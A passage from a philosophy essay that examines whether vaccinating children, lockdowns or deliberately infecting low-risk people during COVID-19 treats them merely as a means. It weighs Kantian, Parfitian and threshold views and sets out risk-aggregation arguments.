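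Giubilini and colleagues think that even a benefit to the child isn't always necessary. Doctors sometimes take bone marrow from a child to save a sibling with leukaemia. The donor has a general anaesthetic and faces a small risk of serious injury, with no medical benefit. Most people accept this if the risk is reasonable and there is no safer way to help. A vaccine would usually burden a child less. They acknowledge that the cases differ because the donor is helping her own family. She may also gain a great deal from growing up with her sibling, which she wouldn't get from a stranger's survival.

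Bambery and colleagues deal with autonomy too quickly when they argue that young children can't make autonomous decisions about medicine, so a vaccination policy can't infringe their autonomy. The researchers who gave hepatitis to children at Willowbrook could have made the same argument. A child's inability to refuse is a reason to be more careful with her, as Bambery and colleagues recognize when they discuss children's vulnerability.

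Giubilini and colleagues note that their proposal follows "the same logic" as the policy many people thought Britain was pursuing in March 2020, which was to build up immunity to protect the vulnerable. They take no position on that policy, but point out that a vaccine could achieve the same aim with far less risk. Anyone who approves of vaccinating children to protect the old but condemns infecting them for the same purpose should be able to explain the difference.

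In 2021, some opponents of vaccinating children against COVID-19 argued that the disease very rarely killed children, that nobody yet knew the long-term risks of the new vaccines, and that the vaccines prevented infection too briefly to do much for anyone else. They said governments had already treated children as mere means by closing their schools and shouldn't do it again. But they accepted that using children can be justified if the burden on them is small enough and the benefit large enough, so they disagreed with supporters of vaccination mostly about the facts.

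The same critics favoured focused protection, which is open to their own objection. If it is wrong to vaccinate a child mainly to protect the old, it must be at least as wrong to let her catch the virus for that reason. They could reply that children would return to school for their own sake, and that any infections would be a side effect, as in case 2. This reply is fair unless they also rely on the children's immunity to justify the reopening.

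### Which differences survive?

The following table compares the three policies as they would affect a healthy young person during an epidemic like COVID-19.

| | Vaccination | Confinement | Infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit to her | Some protection, often small | Little | Some immunity, but only after the illness |
| Risk to her | Very small | Little direct medical risk, but a certain loss of freedom and education | A small risk of death and a larger one of lasting illness |
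| Her role | Becomes less of a threat and also shields others | Stops being a threat | Becomes a threat first and a shield afterwards |
| Chance to refuse | Usually yes, sometimes at a price | Little, but the confinement can end at any time | Little, and nobody can undo the infection |
| Alternatives | Few are as safe | Masks, testing, vaccines | Confinement, or waiting for a vaccine |

Benefit to the person distinguishes vaccination from deliberate infection less reliably than it seems to. Boys get little out of the rubella vaccine, because the disease is usually mild in children and most dangerous to unborn babies. Many countries vaccinate boys anyway, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs them. Evidently a policy can be acceptable even if most of the benefit goes to others, so deliberate infection can't be wrong just because it mainly benefits older people.

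By the estimates above, COVID-19 was about a thousand times as likely to kill an infected person in her early twenties as the influenza vaccine is to kill a child. But this is a difference of degree, because some vaccines are mild infections. The nasal spray that British schoolchildren receive, for example, contains a live but weakened influenza virus. If researchers had made coronavirus infection equally safe, they would in effect have invented a vaccine.

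The difference in the person's role is more fundamental. Frances Kamm uses the term "innocent threat" for someone who endangers others through no fault of her own, like a person whom a villain throws at you. Someone who unknowingly carries a virus is close to being one. Kamm thinks such people have a greater responsibility to avoid harming others than others have to avoid being harmed by them. If an epileptic can take precautions against hitting someone during a seizure, he should, even if protecting themselves would be an equal or slightly smaller burden for the people around him. This responsibility has a limit. A person hurtling towards you may have to swerve into a wall and break a leg, but not if swerving would kill him.

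Lockdown can be permissible even when it does nothing for the people it confines. Kamm points out that confining them is how the government stops the virus, not a side effect. That would be harder to justify if they were no danger to anyone, but since they may infect others, the government is removing a threat rather than exploiting them, to use Quinn's distinction.

Savulescu tries to turn this argument around. He says older people are more likely to need a hospital bed, so they indirectly threaten everyone else who might need one, and this could justify confining them instead of the young. He mentions an objection, which he credits to Kamm, that by the same reasoning we might lock up the likely victims of murder instead of the murderers if that were cheaper and worked better. Savulescu's argument has some force when hospitals are about to collapse. But by his reasoning, the people the virus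 is most likely to kill are responsible for the trouble of saving them.

Whether or not lockdown is justified as a way to stop people from infecting others, that argument doesn't justify deliberately infecting a student, because she would be contagious for a week or two before her immunity protected anyone. If the government wanted only to stop her from infecting people, it could ask her to stay at home. A vaccine also protects others by making her immune, but it doesn't first make her dangerous to them. This difference remains even if the risk to the student is very small.

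The policies differ less clearly in whether people can refuse them. An adult who doesn't want a vaccine can usually refuse it, and under the mandates that van Dijk and Bernstein defend, he loses access to some places but nobody injects him by force. A student can't avoid a virus as effectively, even by staying in her room. Lockdown is worse than either in one respect, because it is compulsory for everyone. But a government can end a lockdown as soon as it realizes the policy was a mistake, whereas it can't undo infections, and some of the infected may be ill for years.

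In practice, the strongest objection to infecting people is that there are alternatives. Giubilini and colleagues hold that a risk to a child is reasonable only if there is no less risky way to get the benefit. A safe vaccine usually meets that condition. Infection could meet it only if no vaccine were likely to arrive in time and confinement had failed or become unbearable, which was much easier to believe in March 2020 than in October.

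A government could remove some of these differences by controlling the infections. In 1777 George Washington ordered the mass inoculation of American soldiers who had never had smallpox. This meant deliberately infecting them, and they had little say in it. But they recovered apart from the rest of the army, so they were less likely to start an outbreak, and inoculation was far less deadly than the smallpox they were likely to catch otherwise. Washington needed healthy troops and was certainly using his men, yet the order gave most of them a better chance of surviving the war. In 2020, no government had good evidence that infecting a healthy twenty-year-old would give her a comparable benefit.

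## If people are used merely as a means, is that always wrong?

Kant wrote that we must never use people merely as a means, and he made no exception for emergencies. But suppose a government had good evidence that infecting low-risk people would save far more people than it would kill, and had no safer way to save them. Even some people who condemn the surgeon in the transplant case might hesitate to say that the government must let thousands die. They could argue that a government that cares about the people it infects doesn't use them *merely* as a means, or they could accept that it does and argue that saving so many lives justifies it.

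### Attitudes and acts

Derek Parfit took the word "merely" literally. On his rough definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you treat someone merely as a means if you use them and regard them as "a mere instrument or tool". You ignore their well-being and moral claims, and would treat them in whatever way best served your aims.

Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, compares two scientists who experiment on animals. One does whatever produces the best data, however much it hurts the animals. The other uses only painless methods, though she knows they work less well. Both use their animals, but only the first scientist uses them merely as a means. She does so even when her experiment happens to be painless, because she would have hurt the animals if that had been slightly more convenient. Parfit also describes bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese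 river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose which of her two rings to give up. They may have wronged her, but in Parfit's view they didn't treat her merely as a means.

Robert Audi's definition is similar. According to Walden's review of Audi's book *Means, Ends, and Persons*, Audi distinguishes using someone solely as a means from using them merely as a means. A passenger who thinks of a bus driver only as a way of getting to work uses him solely as a means, but she would probably want to help if he clutched his chest and gasped. She treats him merely as a means only if she cares about nothing but his usefulness and is disposed not to start caring about anything else.

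If these definitions are right, treating someone merely as a means isn't always wrong. In one of Parfit's examples, a gangster buying coffee regards the barista as he would a vending machine. He would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but it isn't, so he pays. His attitude to her is terrible, but he does nothing wrong by paying.

Parfit concluded that the rule should cover only attitudes. It is wrong to regard people as mere tools, but something else makes an act wrong. He considered but rejected limiting the rule to acts that harm someone without their consent. Suppose the gangster can save his child's life only by bruising a stranger's leg, causing slight, brief pain. Most people would think any other parent may do this, and it would be strange to forbid the gangster from doing it just because he cares nothing for the stranger.

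*Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)* (2011) questions whether the gangster treats the barista as a means or merely as a means. Kleingeld's reply to such cases doesn't depend on the answer. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges children the normal price only because it is in his own interest. Charging that price is right, but the principle he acts on is wrong. Kleingeld similarly thinks that someone who revives a jogger purely to become famous uses her merely as a means, although reviving her is permissible. On this view, "never" applies to the agent's reasoning, and the outward act may still be permissible.

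In case 4, a minister who keeps a campus open so that students will infect each other may be using them merely as a means. It doesn't follow that the campus must close, because the teaching may be worth the risk. However, the teaching could not justify withholding masks or keeping the windows shut.

### Officials who care about the people they infect

Suppose a government infects low-risk people without asking them, as in case 6, but does so conscientiously. It excludes anyone with a weak heart, treats everyone who falls ill and compensates the families of those who die. It would cancel the plan if one person in a hundred were dying. The minister in charge is seventy and would gladly catch the virus in a student's place if his immunity would do as much good.

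On Parfit's definition, these officials don't treat anyone merely as a means, because moral concern limits what they are willing to do. It makes no difference to Parfit that the minister cannot take a student's place, because the minister would do so if he could.

Frances Kamm objected that a slave-holder could escape the charge just as easily, by letting his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. Parfit responded by extending his principle to people who come close to treating someone merely as a means, because they give too little weight to that person's well-being or moral claims. *Parfit and Kant on Treating Persons as Ends (II)* argues that this extension was unnecessary, because such a slave-holder may be letting his slaves rest only to keep them useful, as he would look after his tools. The officials could likewise be treating sick students mainly to keep public support, in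 which case the treatment shows no concern for the students. Screening people even when this made the plan less effective would be better evidence of concern.

A Kantian can reply with a slightly kinder version of Kant's false promiser. This promiser wouldn't murder the lender's family to get the money, and he wouldn't make the promise if losing the money would bankrupt the lender. He has some concern for the lender, so by Parfit's and Audi's definitions he doesn't seem to treat the lender merely as a means. But the false promise is Kant's own example of treating someone merely as a means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these definitions seem to describe something different from what Kant had in mind.

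They also fit everyday complaints rather badly. A woman who loses her savings to a swindler can still say that he was just using her, even if he took care to leave her enough for the rent. The officials' victims could say something similar, since screening and compensation reduce the harm to them but don't give them a say in whether they catch the virus.

Parfit thought that an act can be wrong even if it treats nobody merely as a means. He could therefore agree with Kant that the officials act wrongly, but he would need a different explanation of why.

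### A toe for a life

Parfit's explanation is his Harm Principle, under which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless this is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm isn't too great, given how good the aim is. The principle is more permissive than a flat ban on harming people as a means without their consent, a ban that Parfit thinks has many exceptions.

In one of Parfit's cases, you can save a child's life only by crushing a stranger's toe without the stranger's consent. Crushing a second toe would save your own life too, but you think that would be going too far, so you crush only the first and let yourself die. *Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013) agrees with Parfit that you clearly don't treat the stranger merely as a means, or even come close. Many people would also say that you may crush the first toe. If they are right, it isn't always wrong to harm someone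 as a means without their consent.

The surgeon also harms someone to save lives, but she kills him. Under the Harm Principle, she acts wrongly only if one death is too great a harm to impose for the sake of five lives, and comparing the number of lives doesn't explain why it would be. *Objective Double Effect* suggests an explanation: benefits to some people don't count, or count less, in favour of an act if they come at other people's expense. The surgeon would then have a weaker reason to save the five by operating than to save them with a drug.

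Infection resembles the crushed toe in some ways and the surgeon's operation in others. For most low-risk people, it means a week or so of illness, which is perhaps no worse than a crushed toe. But by the figures in the million-infection example, about one in 4,700 will die. Suppose crushing the stranger's toe carried the same risk of death, because the wound might become infected. It would still seem permissible to crush it if the child would otherwise certainly die.

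However, in the example, it takes about 340 infections to save one life. A closer comparison is crushing the toes of 340 strangers to save one child, with a one in 14 chance that one of the strangers dies. If 1% of the injuries never healed, three or four of the strangers would limp for years. This is still far from cutting out a healthy man's heart, but it is no longer obviously permissible. Infection seems more like the original toe case than it is if we consider only the small risk to each person, and not how many people must be infected to save a life.

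### Never, or not unless the stakes are high enough?

The Harm Principle allows exceptions from the start. Kantians have to decide whether their own rule has any.

On the absolute reading, the prohibition on using people merely as a means has no exceptions. Kleingeld interprets Kant this way and holds that using someone without their consent is mere use even when they ought to consent. This has a harsh result in the toe case, where crushing a stranger's toe would save a child's life. If you ask the stranger and he refuses, you may not crush his toe, even though the child will die. In her 2020 article, Kleingeld explains what the prohibition means and leaves objections to its absoluteness for another occasion.

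An absolutist can avoid that result by putting the exception into the definition of mere use. On Melissa Seymour Fahmy's duty-based account, crushing the stranger's toe isn't mere use if you have no duty to leave it unharmed when a child's life depends on it, so the absolutist can still say that mere use is always wrong. But we then can't use that rule to work out how much harm is too much.

Another possibility is to make the ban absolute only for serious harm. Parfit reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson once held that everyone has an absolute right not to be killed or seriously injured, however many lives that would save, but that we may bruise a stranger's leg to save someone's life. She admitted that some people get nervous about this absolute right when a very large number of lives could be saved.

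Parfit tested such views with a case in which a nuclear power station is about to explode and kill a million people. You can prevent the explosion only by killing an innocent person who is safe underground. He expected most people to agree that you may kill this person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which saving a million people from a nuclear conflagration requires using one person who has no chance to refuse.

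Samuel Kerstein's view allows this answer, because he holds that using people merely as a means is a serious wrong that other considerations can outweigh. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Kant meant the rule as a fundamental principle of practical reason, without exceptions, and worries that Kerstein's view allows moral dilemmas in which a person does wrong whatever she chooses. These objections count against calling the view Kantian, but they hardly show that letting a million people die would be right.

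Treating the rule as one weight among others has a more serious problem. Kamm (2024) explains that a constraint is supposed to have priority over the greater good, not just to weigh against it. If the rule were only a heavy weight on the victim's side, each extra patient the surgeon could save would bring her a little closer to being allowed to operate, and most people don't think it does.

On threshold views, the constraint against using people merely as a means settles the matter until respecting it would have extremely bad consequences. Beyond that point, people may break it. Nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies. If killing one person to save a million is permissible, it is hard to believe that saving 999,999 wouldn't be enough. But many useful distinctions have no precise boundary, and five lives may still be clearly too few.

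A threshold also has to depend on the size of the harm. Saving one life may be enough to justify crushing someone's toe, but killing someone might be justified only if it saves hundreds or thousands. So it matters what kind of harm an infection policy imposes.

### A million small risks or 214 deaths?

The million-infection example can sound very different depending on which accurate description we use. We can say that the government gives each young person a short illness and a one in 4,700 chance of death, or that it kills about 214 people.

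If only the individual risks matter, the case for an exception is quite good. A young person could complain about a week in bed and a small risk, while an older person could complain about dying. Contractualism compares complaints in a similar way.

If the deaths matter, the relevant ratio is roughly fourteen people saved for each person the government kills. Suppose, for illustration, that using people in a way that kills them is permissible only if it saves at least a hundred lives for each life lost. The policy falls far short of that threshold, though it would meet a threshold of ten.

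The ratio of people saved to people killed seems to matter more than the total saved, at least when a policy can be made larger or smaller at will. If it is wrong to kill one person to save fourteen, it should also be wrong to do it 214 times. Otherwise a surgeon could justify her operations by performing enough of them. So a minister probably can't defend the policy just by pointing out that it saves 2,952 people altogether, which is well over a hundred.

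Someone who rejects the second description might say that a risk as small as one in 4,700 doesn't count. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, warns that anyone who ignores small probabilities will reach different decisions depending on how they describe the situation. The chance that a particular student dies may be small enough to ignore, even though the chance that at least one student dies is not. Barrington adds that people who ignore small risks also ignore the difference between a small risk and a much smaller one. A government that ignored this difference would have no reason to screen students or look for a safer dose.

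The opposite approach is to multiply the risk by the number of people exposed, so that exposing 4,700 people to this risk is as bad as killing one of them. Tenenbaum (2017) argues in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* that this reasoning is consequentialist. He thinks that moral constraints apply to kinds of action, and that killing someone, seriously endangering them and failing to guarantee their safety are different kinds, even though the boundaries between them are vague.

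In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a driver is taking food to a town with a famine. The quickest way is across farmland where children often play, and he wouldn't see them from his truck. Tenenbaum thinks the driver must not cross it if there is a serious chance that children are there. But during the harvest, when a strict rule keeps them away, he should take that route, even though he can't be certain that no child has broken the rule.

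This fits the idea that people may impose trivial risks on each other but not serious ones. It also suggests why giving people a vaccine that almost never kills anyone is a different kind of act from infecting them, even though both carry some risk. By contrast, excluding a few students with asthma would only reduce the average risk from one in 4,700 to one in 4,800, which would hardly make a wrong policy permissible.

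It is less clear what kind of act infecting a million people is. To each student, the government fails to guarantee safety, and it also makes her ill. But with so many students, it can be sure that it will cause deaths. At a risk of one in 4,700 each, the chance of at least one death grows quickly with the number infected:

| People infected | Chance that at least one dies |
| --- | --- |
| 47 | About 1% |
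| 3,240 | About 50% |
| 20,000 (a large campus) | Nearly 99% |
| 1,000,000 | Virtually certain |

Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, thinks it very implausible that we should refuse to save many lives just because of a 1% chance of violating a constraint. He guesses that constraints forbid us to set our will against a basic good, such as an innocent person's life, and that someone does this if he acts when a violation is very likely, but not if he takes a small chance of one. If the relevant violation is causing an innocent person's death, this view would allow an experiment on 47 people but condemn a national programme, even though every participant faced the same risk.

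But a policy can't be wrong merely because it is nearly certain to kill someone. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, asks whether we may keep running small risks of death to spare other people headaches, knowing that if we do it often enough somebody will eventually die. It seems that we may. Governments build roads knowing that people will die on them. *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks* replies to Dougherty's argument that accepting such risks is inconsistent with believing we should save a life rather than give small benefits to many people. It says the argument depends on an ambiguity about what is permissible, because it may be permissible to do each of many things but not to do them all. So even if a government may expose any one student to the virus, it doesn't follow that it may expose a million.

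Roads also differ from the infection policy in that a road works just as well if nobody crashes on it, whereas the policy depends on the infections, including the 214 that turn out to be fatal. The government therefore can't treat the deaths from infection as unrelated accidents.

The expected deaths should therefore count, but not as 214 organ thefts, because the plan doesn't need anyone to die and each person is very likely to survive. The threshold for an exception should be lower than the surgeon's, though it is hard to say how much lower. At fourteen lives saved for each life lost, an exception is doubtful. An exception would be easier to defend for the Dutch researchers' COVID-19 plan, which in their model prevented 400 deaths for each one it caused, than for their 1918 influenza plan, which prevented about eight.

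### When there is another way

All of this assumes that nothing safer would work. This is an explicit condition of Parfit's Harm Principle, and threshold views require it too. Nobody would excuse the killing at the power station if the killer could have prevented the explosion by turning off a valve.

The ratio of fourteen people saved to one killed is the wrong one to use if the government could have saved most of those people without infecting anyone. Suppose that masks, testing and temporary restrictions would save 90% of the 2,952 older people. The infection policy would then save only 295 more people than the restrictions, and it would kill 214. If the restrictions would save 93%, the policy's 214 deaths would slightly outnumber the additional people it saved.

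Restrictions also do harm, so "the only way" has to mean the only way that avoids unreasonable harm. But a government that cited the harm of restrictions as its justification would have to show that it was comparable to the 214 deaths and the lasting illness among survivors.

A safe and effective vaccine would make an exception even harder to justify. Even if the vaccine were still a few months away, the government could count only the lives that infecting people would save before it arrived and that temporary restrictions couldn't save.

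Another alternative is to ask for volunteers. If enough low-risk people would agree to be infected, the government doesn't need to infect anyone who hasn't agreed. If too few would agree, even after the government had explained the plan honestly and offered fair terms, compulsion might be necessary. But their refusal would also be evidence that many low-risk people didn't think the benefit was worth the risk to them.
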